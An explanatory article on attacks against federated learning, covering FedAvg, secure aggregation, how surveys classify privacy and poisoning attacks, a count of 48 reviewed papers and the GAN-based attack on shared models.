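# Attacks on federated learning: their goals, how they are classified, and why they are tested on MNIST and CIFAR

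## How federated learning works and where an attacker can act

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Each participant, called a client, may be a phone or a hospital. The client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a central server, which combines the clients' updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind the photos people take and the text they type on their phones, which are good training material but which few people would want to upload. Google has since used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a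 survey of the field by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019).

Federated learning leaves the raw data with the clients, which creates two weaknesses. Clients compute their updates from their data, so an update can reveal some of it, and some attacks use this to recover participants' data. The server also cannot inspect the data, so it has little evidence for telling an honest update from a manipulated one, and other attacks use this to corrupt the model.

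### One round of training

The model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each parameter must change to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves all parameters a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

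Federated learning spreads this work over rounds, and Avent and colleagues divide each round into five steps. The server first selects some clients, such as phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current global model. Each client then trains the model on its local data. The server collects the updates, and may drop slow clients once enough others have reported. Finally, it applies the combined update to the global model. For a typical phone application, Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

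The most common rule for combining the results is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. It weights each client by the number of examples it trained on:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s parameters after local training, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new global model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write the same rule in terms of updates, so the new model is the old one plus the weighted average of the clients' changes.

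Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples. After local training, their values are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The server weights these by each client's share of the examples, so the new global value is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.51. The smallest client raised its value by 0.40, but the global value rises by only 0.01, largely because the largest client lowered its value and has six times the weight. However, the formula doesn't limit what a client can send. If the smallest client returns 10.90 instead of 0.90, the global value jumps to 1.51. Clients also report their own example counts, which the server cannot check against the data.

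FedAvg grew out of a simpler procedure, FedSGD. In FedSGD, each selected client computes one gradient at the current global model and sends it to the server, which takes one step using the weighted average of the gradients. McMahan and colleagues compute each gradient on all of the client's data, while *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that uses a sample. The result is the same if each client takes the step itself and the server averages the resulting models. FedAvg extends this second version by letting clients take many steps before the server averages their models. For example, a client that goes through 600 examples five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps per round.

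FedAvg's advantage over FedSGD is that it needs fewer rounds of communication. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues trained a small image network to 99% accuracy in 626 rounds with FedSGD and 20 with FedAvg when every client had a random share of the data. When most clients had only two of the ten digits, FedSGD took 483 rounds and FedAvg took 229.

An attack's success against FedSGD is weak evidence that it would succeed against FedAvg. A FedSGD update is a single gradient, computed at a model the server knows exactly. A FedAvg update combines the effects of many gradients, and the client computes all but the first of them at intermediate models that never leave the device. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that a sum of many gradients from a dense network is harder to attack, though attacks remain possible.

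### Many phones or a few hospitals

There are two broad kinds of federation. Cross-device federations consist of thousands to billions of phones and similar devices, and only a tiny fraction take part in a given round. Cross-silo federations join organisations such as banks or hospitals, usually no more than a hundred. Khan and colleagues describe all members of a cross-silo federation as taking part in every round.

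An attacker's influence depends heavily on the kind of federated system. If an attacker controls one phone in a population of a million, and the server picks 1,000 phones at random each round, that phone takes part once in a thousand rounds on average, which may mean once in the whole training run. One hospital among ten with equal amounts of data supplies a tenth of every average. A malicious phone is harder to track, however, because the server in a cross-device system generally cannot address a particular phone, and so cannot easily keep a record of clients that have behaved suspiciously. Avent and colleagues also estimate that at least 5% of the phones in a round tend to drop out, so a missing update doesn't show that a phone is malicious.

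### Uneven data, real and simulated

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn separately from the same source. In federated learning, this means each client's data look like a random sample of the whole. Real clients' data rarely do, because people photograph different things and slant their handwriting differently, and some use an app far more than others. Such non-IID data complicate defence because an honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update.

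Few researchers have many phones to experiment on, so they simulate the clients with public data, and six image collections recur in work on attacks. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has exactly the same format, with ten kinds of clothing in place of the digits. EMNIST adds handwritten letters from the same American archive that MNIST came from. Its fullest version has 814,255 images in 62 classes, but *Personalized Multi-tier Federated Learning* (2024) lists five others, two of them with digits only, so "EMNIST" in a paper can mean 62 classes or ten. FEMNIST, the only one of the six that comes divided by user, is EMNIST sorted by writer, which Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) prepared for federated experiments in *LEAF*. Its 3,550 writers serve as clients and hold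 805,263 images in total, about 227 each. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes.

For the other five, the experimenter has to create simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues divided MNIST among clients in two ways. In the first, they shuffled the training images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients, which makes the data IID. In the second, they sorted the images by digit, split them into 200 groups of 300 and gave each client two groups, so that most clients had images of only two digits. They called this second division pathological and meant it as a stress test.

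Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used the Dirichlet distribution to vary client data between those extremes. Each draw from this distribution is a list of shares that add up to one. For each of 100 simulated clients, they drew ten shares, one per CIFAR-10 class, and filled the client's quota of 500 images in those proportions. The parameter α controls how much the draws differ. At α = 100 the clients are nearly alike, and two images picked from the same client belong to the same class about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for perfectly mixed data. At α = 0.1 the figure is 92%, and nearly all of a typical client's images belong to one class.

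Heavy skew in the clients' data damages training even without an attacker. Hsu and colleagues ran plain FedAvg with 100 clients, five of which took part in each round and made one pass over their data. Accuracy fell to around 35% as the clients' data grew more different, compared with 86% for ordinary centralised training. The harm from a poisoning attack in such a setting has to be measured against the already poor accuracy of the model without the attack.

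The meaning of α also varies between papers, which matters when comparing experiments. Hsu and colleagues multiply it by class shares that sum to one. *FedCM* (2021), a paper on training methods, multiplies it by a list of ones, so with ten classes its α is equivalent to one ten times larger in Hsu and colleagues' convention. At α = 1, two images from the same client belong to the same class 55% of the time under the first convention and 18% under the second. Other papers divide each class among the clients instead, which also gives clients unequal amounts of data. When *Federated Learning with Projected Trajectory Regularization* (2023) divided Fashion-MNIST among ten clients this way at α = 0.01, the smallest client received 2,602 images and the largest 12,032.

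These schemes mainly vary which labels each client holds and, in some cases, how many examples. Avent and colleagues list other ways that real clients differ, such as attaching the same label to things that look different, or different labels to the same thing. Splitting CIFAR-10 by class produces neither of these differences. Caldas and colleagues count artificial partitions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 among the popular datasets that do not model a federation realistically.

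### Where an attacker can stand

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (2022), a review of 48 papers, distinguishes three points where an attacker can act: a client, the server, and the connection between them, where the attacker can eavesdrop.

A client sees all the global model's parameters in every round it joins. It can alter its own training data, change how it trains, or skip training and send arbitrary numbers. It cannot see other clients' data or individual updates, only their combined effect on the next global model. An attacker who controls several clients can coordinate what they send. Some published attacks also assume that the attacker can read the honest clients' updates before composing its own. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical because an attacker who waits for the slowest honest client risks missing the upload deadline.

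The server sees much more than a client does. It receives the updates of all selected clients in every round and, without further protection, can examine each one separately, though it never receives the raw data. A hostile server could also easily corrupt the model by tampering with the averaging or with the model it sends out, but the literature mostly attributes such attacks to clients. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats corrupting the model as an attack by participants alone, while both participants and the server may try to recover data.

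An eavesdropper who can read the traffic sees the updates that clients send and the global models that the server returns, which is much the same as what the server sees on those connections. Encrypting the connections hides most of this. An outsider who can also change messages in transit can replace a client's update, with the same effect as taking over the client. P V and colleagues also count users of the finished model as possible outside attackers, though they have access to the model only after training.

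A passive attacker only observes, while an active one interferes with the training. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, while a malicious server may deviate from the protocol. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) uses the term semi-honest for honest-but-curious and also allows for collusion, in which users pool what they know with the server. An attacker has white-box access if it can read the model's parameters, and black-box access if it can only feed the model inputs and look at the outputs. Because the server sends the model to the clients, attacks from inside a federation are normally white-box. A phone that joins only one round keeps a copy of the model that goes out of date, which Avent and colleagues call stale white-box access.

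### Secure aggregation

The averaging formula requires only sums, so a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation can hide the individual updates from the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a version designed for phones. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The server receives values that look random, but the secret numbers cancel when it adds all the values together.

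For example, three clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 9 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. A and B agree on the number 30, A and C on 88, and B and C on 45. In each pair, the client earlier in the alphabet adds the agreed number and the other subtracts it. A computes 5 + 30 + 88 = 123 and sends 23. B sends 9 − 30 + 45 = 24. C computes 4 − 88 − 45 = −129 and sends 71. The server adds 23, 24 and 71 to get 118, which is 18 modulo 100, the correct total. For a weighted average, clients multiply their updates by their example counts before masking them, and the server divides the sum by the total count, which it obtains in the same way.

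When a phone drops out, its partners' secrets no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client give pieces of its secrets to the others, so that if enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the uncancelled secrets. A server could exploit this by pretending that a client had dropped out and asking for the means to unmask it. To prevent this, each client adds a second random mask to its update, and the surviving clients help remove only one of the two masks for any given client. Requiring help from more than half of the clients is enough against an honest-but-curious server, but the requirement rises to two thirds if the server may lie about dropouts, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of a limited number of clients. All three thresholds assume that the clients follow the protocol. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client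 sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

The server still receives the sum of the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model in which certain parameters change only if the user has typed a certain word. The server could work out a user's recent vocabulary from a single update, but the sum shows only that someone in the group typed the word. The protection is therefore weaker in smaller groups. It also makes poisoning harder to stop, because a server that cannot inspect individual updates cannot pick out a poisoned one, and many forms of robust aggregation (combining rules that limit the pull of outlying updates) depend on that inspection.

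It is hard to tell how widely secure aggregation is used. Chen and colleagues report that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed (five of the nine they list) lack it. But two of those five are simulators that serve no real clients, and the other three offer homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted numbers that can be used to build the same protection.

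## How surveys classify attacks by goal, method and threat type

A description of an attack on federated learning has to include the attacker's goal, the method, and the security property the attack breaks. These are partly independent. For example, an attacker who wants the model to read sevens as ones can mislabel training images or write a harmful update directly, but an attacker might also mislabel images just to make the model worse. Surveys combine the three in different ways and sometimes use one word for different things, so even a simple figure, such as the share of papers about backdoors, depends on the definition used.

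### What the attacker wants

Most schemes first separate attacks meant to learn about the clients' data from attacks meant to change how the model behaves. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020) made this distinction in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, call the two groups "privacy attacks" and "attacks to the federated model", and P V and colleagues call them "information-stealing" and "performance-impairment" threats. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses "adversarial attack" only for attempts to degrade the model, while Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use it for both groups.

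Attacks on private data differ in how much they reveal. Suppose several hospitals train a model to detect a lung disease in X-rays. A reconstruction attack gives the attacker a patient's X-ray, or a likeness of it. Membership inference reveals only whether an X-ray that the attacker already has was among the training images. If it was, the attacker may learn that the patient attended one of those hospitals. Property inference reveals something the model does not need to predict about a dataset as a whole, for example that most of one hospital's patients are over seventy.

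Membership inference works because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it trained on than on new ones. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe an attack by Nasr and colleagues that worked less well in federated learning than in centralised training, so Nasr and colleagues added two ways of interfering. In the first, the attacker changes the shared model to raise its loss on the record being tested. If a client holds that record, its next round of training lowers the loss again; otherwise, the loss tends to stay closer to the raised level. In the second, a hostile server stops sending one client the new global model. The client then trains only on its own data, so its model partly memorises that data and membership becomes easier to detect.

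Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues illustrate property inference with an attacker who wants to know whether a face-detection model's training images include blue-eyed people. The property may belong to one client or to the whole population of clients. P V and colleagues note that some of these attacks need only the global model, so secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, does not prevent them. They also describe source inference, which identifies the client a record came from.

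Attackers who want to change the model's behaviour may have any of three aims. Another example from Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues is a face-recognition lock on a house. An attacker might get the lock to admit five particular strangers, which is targeted misclassification, or anyone who wears a polka-dot bow, which is a backdoor with the bow as its trigger. An untargeted attacker would just want the lock to make mistakes about everybody.

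Some attackers have other goals. Free-riders pretend to train so that they can collect the finished model or a payment for taking part. Two clients can also use the shared model as a covert channel, where one changes the model slightly and the other reads a message from the change. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to the finished model so that the model gets it wrong, without interfering with training. Evasion works in much the same way however the model was trained, but a client in a federation has the advantage of a copy of the model to practise on.

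### What the attacker does

Data poisoning changes the examples a client trains on. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples wrong labels. The attacker can swap two chosen labels for a targeted attack or shuffle labels at random for an untargeted one. The attacker can also alter the images or bring in images from an unrelated source. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps all the labels correct but modifies an image slightly so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of another class. P V and colleagues consider clean-label poisoning unfeasible when clients' data are non-IID.

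In model poisoning, the attacker changes the client's update. A crude attacker sends random numbers, while a more careful one searches for an update that does the intended damage but stays close to the previous round's global model, so that it looks ordinary. Data poisoning also produces a harmful update, because the client computes its update from the bad data, so Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues reserve "model poisoning" for attackers who tamper with the update directly.

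Attackers who want data can often just analyse the updates or global models they receive. Enthoven and Al-Ars regard such passive attacks as the more dangerous kind because they are generally impossible to detect. But privacy attacks can also be active, as the two additions to Nasr and colleagues' attack show.

A client can also lie about its number of examples, which sets its weight under FedAvg. This fits none of these methods well, because the attacker alters neither the training examples nor the update. The three clients in the earlier example have 100, 300 and 600 examples and local values of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. With honest counts, their weighted average is 0.51. If the smallest client claims 9,100 examples, its weight rises from 10% to 91% and the average becomes 0.91 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.861. Enthoven and Al-Ars list influence over the aggregation as a weakness separate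 from control of the data or the update. *A survey on vulnerability of federated learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) classifies a false example count as tampering with data.

### Which security property the attack breaks

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people learn the information, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system or its data, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) links inference attacks to breaches of confidentiality, and poisoning to breaches of integrity and availability.

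Integrity attacks are harder to separate from availability attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the latest final edition of AI 100-2, the general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It indexes attacks on predictive models by the property they violate. Data poisoning is listed under availability, while targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and evasion are listed under integrity. Reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction (copying a model by querying it) are classed as privacy compromises. Model poisoning is listed under availability, integrity and a fourth heading for supply-chain attacks, with a different code number each time. The repetition makes sense because altering updates is a method, and the property it violates depends on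 the attacker's goal.

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, the review of 48 papers, describes all poisoning as an attack on integrity, whereas NIST's index classes untargeted poisoning as a breach of availability. Outside machine learning, availability usually means that a service responds. A digit reader with 10% accuracy still answers every query, but it is unavailable in the sense that nobody could use it. An attack meant to breach integrity can also reduce availability as a side effect. If it makes a model misread every image of one class out of ten, and the classes are equally common, overall accuracy can fall by up to ten percentage points.

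NIST (2026) released a draft successor to AI 100-2 on 9 November, with a new index for attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that acts on its own. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is still the one to cite.

### How the schemes fit together

Enthoven and Al-Ars describe each attack by four characteristics: whether the attacker is a client or the server, whether the attack is active or passive, whether it needs white-box or black-box access, and what its goal is. The four goals are sample reconstruction, information inference, model corruption and runtime misclassification (their name for evasion). *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* uses almost the same four characteristics, which it calls access point, mode, observation and purpose, but adds the external eavesdropper as a third access point. Enthoven and Al-Ars leave eavesdroppers out because they assume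 encrypted connections, and they treat someone who impersonates the server as a hostile server.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give more weight to timing. They sort attacks on the model by when they happen (during training or use) and how often (in one round or many), as well as by objective and the part that the attacker poisons. They sort privacy attacks by what the attacker learns. *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (2022) observes that earlier surveys divided attacks by either phase or the attacker's position, and combines the two in one grid. P V and colleagues name four broad classes (targeted, untargeted, inference and reconstruction) and then describe individual threats, including some that other schemes omit, such as flooding the server with traffic.

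*A Taxonomy of Attacks on Federated Learning* (Jere, Farnan and Koushanfar, 2021) is one of the earlier classifications specific to attacks on federated learning. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* calls it well thought out but notes that it covers only a small share of published attacks and doesn't address how applicable they are.

Xie and colleagues classify attacks by the path they take. In data-to-model attacks, such as label flipping, the attacker tampers only with data to harm the model. In model-to-model attacks, the attacker tampers with updates to stop training from converging. Model-to-data attacks extract private information from updates or models. Composite attacks, such as backdoor injection, tamper with both data and updates.

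The table sets the terms side by side. Its first column uses the plainest name for each attack.

| Attack | Enthoven and Al-Ars | *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* | Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | P V and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Sample reconstruction; information inference if the result is only a likeness | Model inversion, or attribute inference | Feature inference, or reconstruction | Model-to-data | Reconstruction (privacy) | Reconstruction and inversion |
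| Membership inference | Information inference | Membership inference | Membership inference | Model-to-data | Membership inference (privacy) | Membership inference |
| Property inference | Information inference | Property inference | Property inference, or attribute inference | Model-to-data | Property inference (privacy) | Attribute or property inference |
| Untargeted poisoning | Model corruption | Model corruption | Untargeted attack | Data-to-model or model-to-model | Data or model poisoning (availability) | Untargeted attack |
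| Targeted misclassification | Model corruption | Model corruption or backdoor | Targeted or backdoor attack | Data-to-model if by label flipping | Targeted poisoning (integrity) | Targeted attack |
| Backdoor | Model corruption | Backdoor | Targeted or backdoor attack | Composite | Backdoor poisoning (integrity) | Backdoor attack |
| Evasion | Runtime misclassification | No category | Inference-time attack | No category | Evasion (integrity) | Evasion attack |

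Xie and colleagues define each category by a goal as well as a method, so some attacks fit none of them. A client that plants a backdoor by altering only its training data would belong under data-to-model by method, but that category is for attacks that degrade performance, and a good backdoor leaves performance on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. The same problem arises with attackers who alter only their updates and want a specific result. Xie and colleagues place several attacks on recommendation systems under model-to-model, although that category is for attacks meant to prevent convergence and these are meant to get certain items recommended more often.

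### One backdoor under every scheme

Several of the surveys discuss a backdoor attack on federated learning that Bagdasaryan and colleagues published in 2018. An attacking client trains on images that share a particular feature and carry a label the attacker chose, then scales up its update so that the backdoor remains after averaging.

Enthoven and Al-Ars classify this attack as an active, client-side attack that aims to corrupt the model and is possible with white-box or black-box access. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* also classifies it as active and client-side, but lists only white-box access and treats backdoors as a separate purpose. Under Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues' criteria, it is a training-time attack with a targeted or backdoor objective. It counts as model poisoning because the attacker enlarges the update, and it can be carried out once or repeatedly. In the grid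 of *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses*, it belongs with attacks by local workers (clients) in the training phase.

Xie and colleagues classify the attack as composite because the client changes both its data and its update. In the NIST index, it is an integrity violation that fits both "backdoor poisoning", which describes its result, and "model poisoning", which describes its method. P V and colleagues group it with performance-impairment threats, which is odd because the attack succeeds only if nobody notices a loss of performance.

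If the client left its update at normal size, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues would call the attack data poisoning instead of model poisoning, and Xie and colleagues would have the difficulty described above. The classification by goal would stay the same in every scheme. The surveys also describe the enlargement differently. Enthoven and Al-Ars describe a client that claims to hold a very large number of examples, while Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe one that multiplies its update by a factor. Both methods increase the client's influence on the average, but a server that ignored reported counts would stop only the first.

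### Words that change meaning between surveys

"Model inversion" is the most confusing term because surveys use it for different attacks. Enthoven and Al-Ars use it for an older attack by Fredrikson and colleagues on linear models. The attacker knows some facts about a person, such as age and gender, and the model's output for that person, and tries every possible value of a missing private fact to see which fits best. A later version produces a generalised image for a given label, such as a typical face for a name. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* applies the term to any attack that infers sensitive inputs to the model, including attacks that recover whole training images from gradients. Enthoven and Al-Ars call those attacks sample reconstruction. The NIST index has an entry for reconstruction but none for model inversion.

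Enthoven and Al-Ars, with good reason, classify an attack that uses a generative network, a model trained to produce new images, as information inference rather than reconstruction. One can compare a reconstruction with the original and measure how close it is, but an attack that generates a plausible member of a class may reveal a great deal about the data without reproducing any image that a client holds. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues classify the same attack as feature inference, their name for reconstruction. A reader who sees "reconstruction" in a summary table therefore can't tell whether the attacker recovered a particular photograph or generated a plausible image of the same class.

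The term "attribute inference" is especially confusing because its two meanings concern different victims. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* uses it as a synonym for model inversion, where the attacker learns an input such as one patient's diagnosis. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use it as a synonym for property inference, where the attacker may learn only what proportion of a hospital's patients have the diagnosis. A defence that obscures individual records might stop the first attack but not the second.

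The word "inference" also has two meanings. In machine learning, it means running a trained model to get predictions, so an "inference-time attack" is an evasion attack. In "inference attack", it means deducing information about data, which attackers usually do during training.

Surveys disagree about which attacks count as backdoors, as well as about terminology. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues treat "targeted or backdoor attacks" as one class because the attacker adds a second task while preserving the model's performance on the first. They divide this class into two subtypes, attacks on specific inputs and attacks that use a pattern. The NIST index lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning separately. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* also separates backdoors from other poisoning, but by their effect on accuracy. What it calls model corruption lowers the model's accuracy on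 its main task, possibly only for certain classes, while backdoors leave that accuracy intact.

This criterion separates two similar attacks. Tolpegin and colleagues flipped the labels of one class to another, and the review classifies their paper as model corruption. Bhagoji and colleagues made the model misclassify chosen examples that contained no trigger, and the review classifies their two papers as backdoors. If a backdoor needs a trigger, all three papers are about targeted misclassification.

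Requiring a backdoor to have a trigger makes its attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs that receive the attacker's label, more informative. With a trigger, an attacker can use the backdoor on inputs that didn't exist during training, and a rate of 100% means that the trigger worked on every test image that carried it. Without one, the targets may be a handful of images, or a single image that the attacker trained on, so a rate of 100% shows much less. The distinction is not always clear, because a trigger can be a naturally occurring feature, such as the colour of a car, and a narrow enough class of inputs begins to resemble a trigger. For example, Xie and colleagues list the edge-case attack, which mislabels unusual inputs that few honest clients hold, among attacks on class labels, while P V and colleagues call it a backdoor.

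Surveys also differ over what "white-box" describes. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* marks Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping as white-box, and a client receives the model's parameters. Xie and colleagues consider data-to-model attacks such as label flipping black-box, because the attacker doesn't need to see the parameters. The first classification reflects the access an attacker has, while the second reflects the access the attack uses. The second is more useful for judging risk, since an attack that needs less access works in more settings. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues find "white-box" and "black-box" too coarse for federated learning, so they list what each party knows and note any extra knowledge an attack requires, such as the labels that other clients hold.

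### How 48 papers fall into the categories

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* classified 48 papers using its scheme, and the counts show which attacks researchers had studied by 2021. The figures below for membership inference, property inference and model corruption were counted from the review's list of papers. The others are totals given in the review itself.

| Dimension | Category | Papers | Share of 48 |
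|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Privacy, all kinds | 29 | 60% |
| | Model inversion | 18 | 38% |
| | Membership inference | 8 | 17% |
| | Property inference | 5 | 10% |
| | Poisoning, all kinds | 19 | 39% |
| | Backdoor | 13 | 27% |
| | Model corruption | 9 | 19% |
| Mode | Active | 30 | 62% |
| | Passive | 26 | 54% |
| Observation | White-box | 44 | 92% |
| | Black-box | 9 | 19% |
| Access point | Client | 44 | 92% |
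| | Server | 15 | 31% |
| | Eavesdropper | 10 | 21% |

The review suggests that more papers study privacy because supporters of federated learning promote it as a way to protect privacy, which makes that claim a natural one to test. Each of the 48 papers falls under either privacy or poisoning, and none falls under both. The narrower categories overlap because one paper can contain several attacks or several versions of one attack. Three papers test both model corruption and backdoors, and two test two kinds of privacy attack. Eight include both an active and a passive mode.

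Overlap is greatest for the access point, where the shares add up to 144%. Anyone who obtains a client's gradient can try to reconstruct data from it, whether that is the server or an eavesdropper. The review marks eight reconstruction papers as possible from all three positions, the client's included. This is generous to the client, which in ordinary federated learning sees only the combined effect of other clients' updates. Enthoven and Al-Ars list one of the eight, the gradient attack of Zhu and colleagues, as a server-side attack only. Without those eight papers, the client-side share would fall to about three quarters. (The list of papers yields 43 client-side and 45 white-box papers where the text gives 44 for each, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

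The white-box figure of 92% is high partly because every client holds the model. As the label-flipping example shows, it includes attacks that never use the parameters, so fewer than 92% of the attacks need white-box access.

Among the entries for single papers, all 19 poisoning papers involve an active attacker, as poisoning requires, but so do 11 of the 29 privacy papers. A defence that assumes the server only observes therefore leaves more than a third of the privacy papers unaddressed. Of the 15 papers with a hostile server, 14 are about privacy and only one is about poisoning, which fits the general habit of blaming clients for corrupted models.

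The backdoor count depends on how a backdoor is defined. If a backdoor needs a trigger, both papers by Bhagoji and colleagues drop out, and the total falls from 13 to at most 11, or 23%. The model inversion count would also fall under Enthoven and Al-Ars's stricter definition of reconstruction, because its 18 papers include attacks that generate likenesses.

The reviewers' search terms may also have affected the balance. Their database queries combined "federated learning" or "collaborative learning" with "inference attack", "privacy attack" or "poisoning attack". Two of the three attack phrases favour privacy, and none mentions backdoors or reconstruction. The reviewers also searched journals, conferences and reference lists by hand, and reported that the reference lists added only a few papers, so the bias may be small. A bigger limitation is that the count stops at 2021, so it can't show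 whether privacy attacks still outnumber poisoning attacks among papers published since.

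## Imitating another participant's data with a generative network

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed how a client can generate images that resemble data it has never held, such as photographs of another participant's face. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* identifies this as the first attack on federated learning. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that federated learning is "fundamentally broken". However, the attack produces a likeness of a class of data, which may not resemble any training image, and it relies on assumptions that many federations don't meet.

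### Training a generator against a discriminator

The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real and did not come from the generator. Training pulls one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

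Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is a list of random numbers, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from them, $D$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to an image being real, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. Training the discriminator raises the quantity, and training the generator lowers it. If the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the quantity is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its images score 0.6, the quantity falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4 = −1.02. Ideally, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, so the discriminator can do no better than give every image 0.5.

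The generator never receives a real image and improves only through the discriminator's scores. Hitaj and colleagues compare it to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's feedback. An attacker can therefore imitate data it doesn't have, as long as someone else trains the discriminator on that data, as the other clients do in federated learning.

### Using the shared model as the discriminator

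In an example from Hitaj and colleagues, the victim has images of 3s and 1s, while the attacker has only 1s and wants to know what the 3s look like. All participants announce their labels before training, so the attacker knows the class of 3s exists. The attacker also announces an extra class of its own, for which it has no real images.

The victim trains the shared model on its digits and uploads the changes. The attacker downloads the model, uses a copy as the discriminator, and trains a generator until the copy classifies the generated images as 3s. The attacker then labels those images with its extra class, adds them to its training data, trains its local model and uploads the result. The two sides repeat this until training ends.

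The false label matters because a classifier can tell 3s from other digits by fairly rough features, which an image can have without looking much like a 3. Once the attacker has trained the shared model to put imitation 3s in the extra class, the model is likely to put some of the victim's real 3s there too. The victim's next round of training corrects these errors by making the model more sensitive to details that separate real 3s from the imitations. The attacker then downloads the model and uses it to improve the generator. In effect, the shared model is a discriminator that the victim trains on real images and the attacker trains on generated ones.

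Hitaj and colleagues compared the attack with a passive version that left out the false label. They trained until the shared model was more than 97% accurate, and the version with the false label produced visibly sharper 0s and 3s.

### The tests on digits and faces

The main tests used a system in which participants take turns downloading the model, training it and uploading a chosen share of the changes. The MNIST tests had two participants, a victim who held the digits 0 to 4 and an attacker who held 5 to 9 plus the extra class. The attacker produced recognisable digits both when the participants exchanged all the parameters and when they uploaded only 10% of them.

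For faces, Hitaj and colleagues used the AT&T collection, which has ten greyscale photographs of each of 40 people. They first ran a test with two participants, giving 20 people's photographs to the victim and the other 20 people's to the attacker. In a second test, 40 honest participants each held one person's photographs, and the attacker, the 41st participant, had no data. The attacker still generated a recognisable likeness of the victim's face. In the two-participant test, some of the generated faces were noisy, especially when participants uploaded few parameters.

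The evidence is a set of pictures, with no success rate or measure of similarity. Each generated digit appears above or below the closest training image. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so any well-formed 3 will closely match at least one of them.

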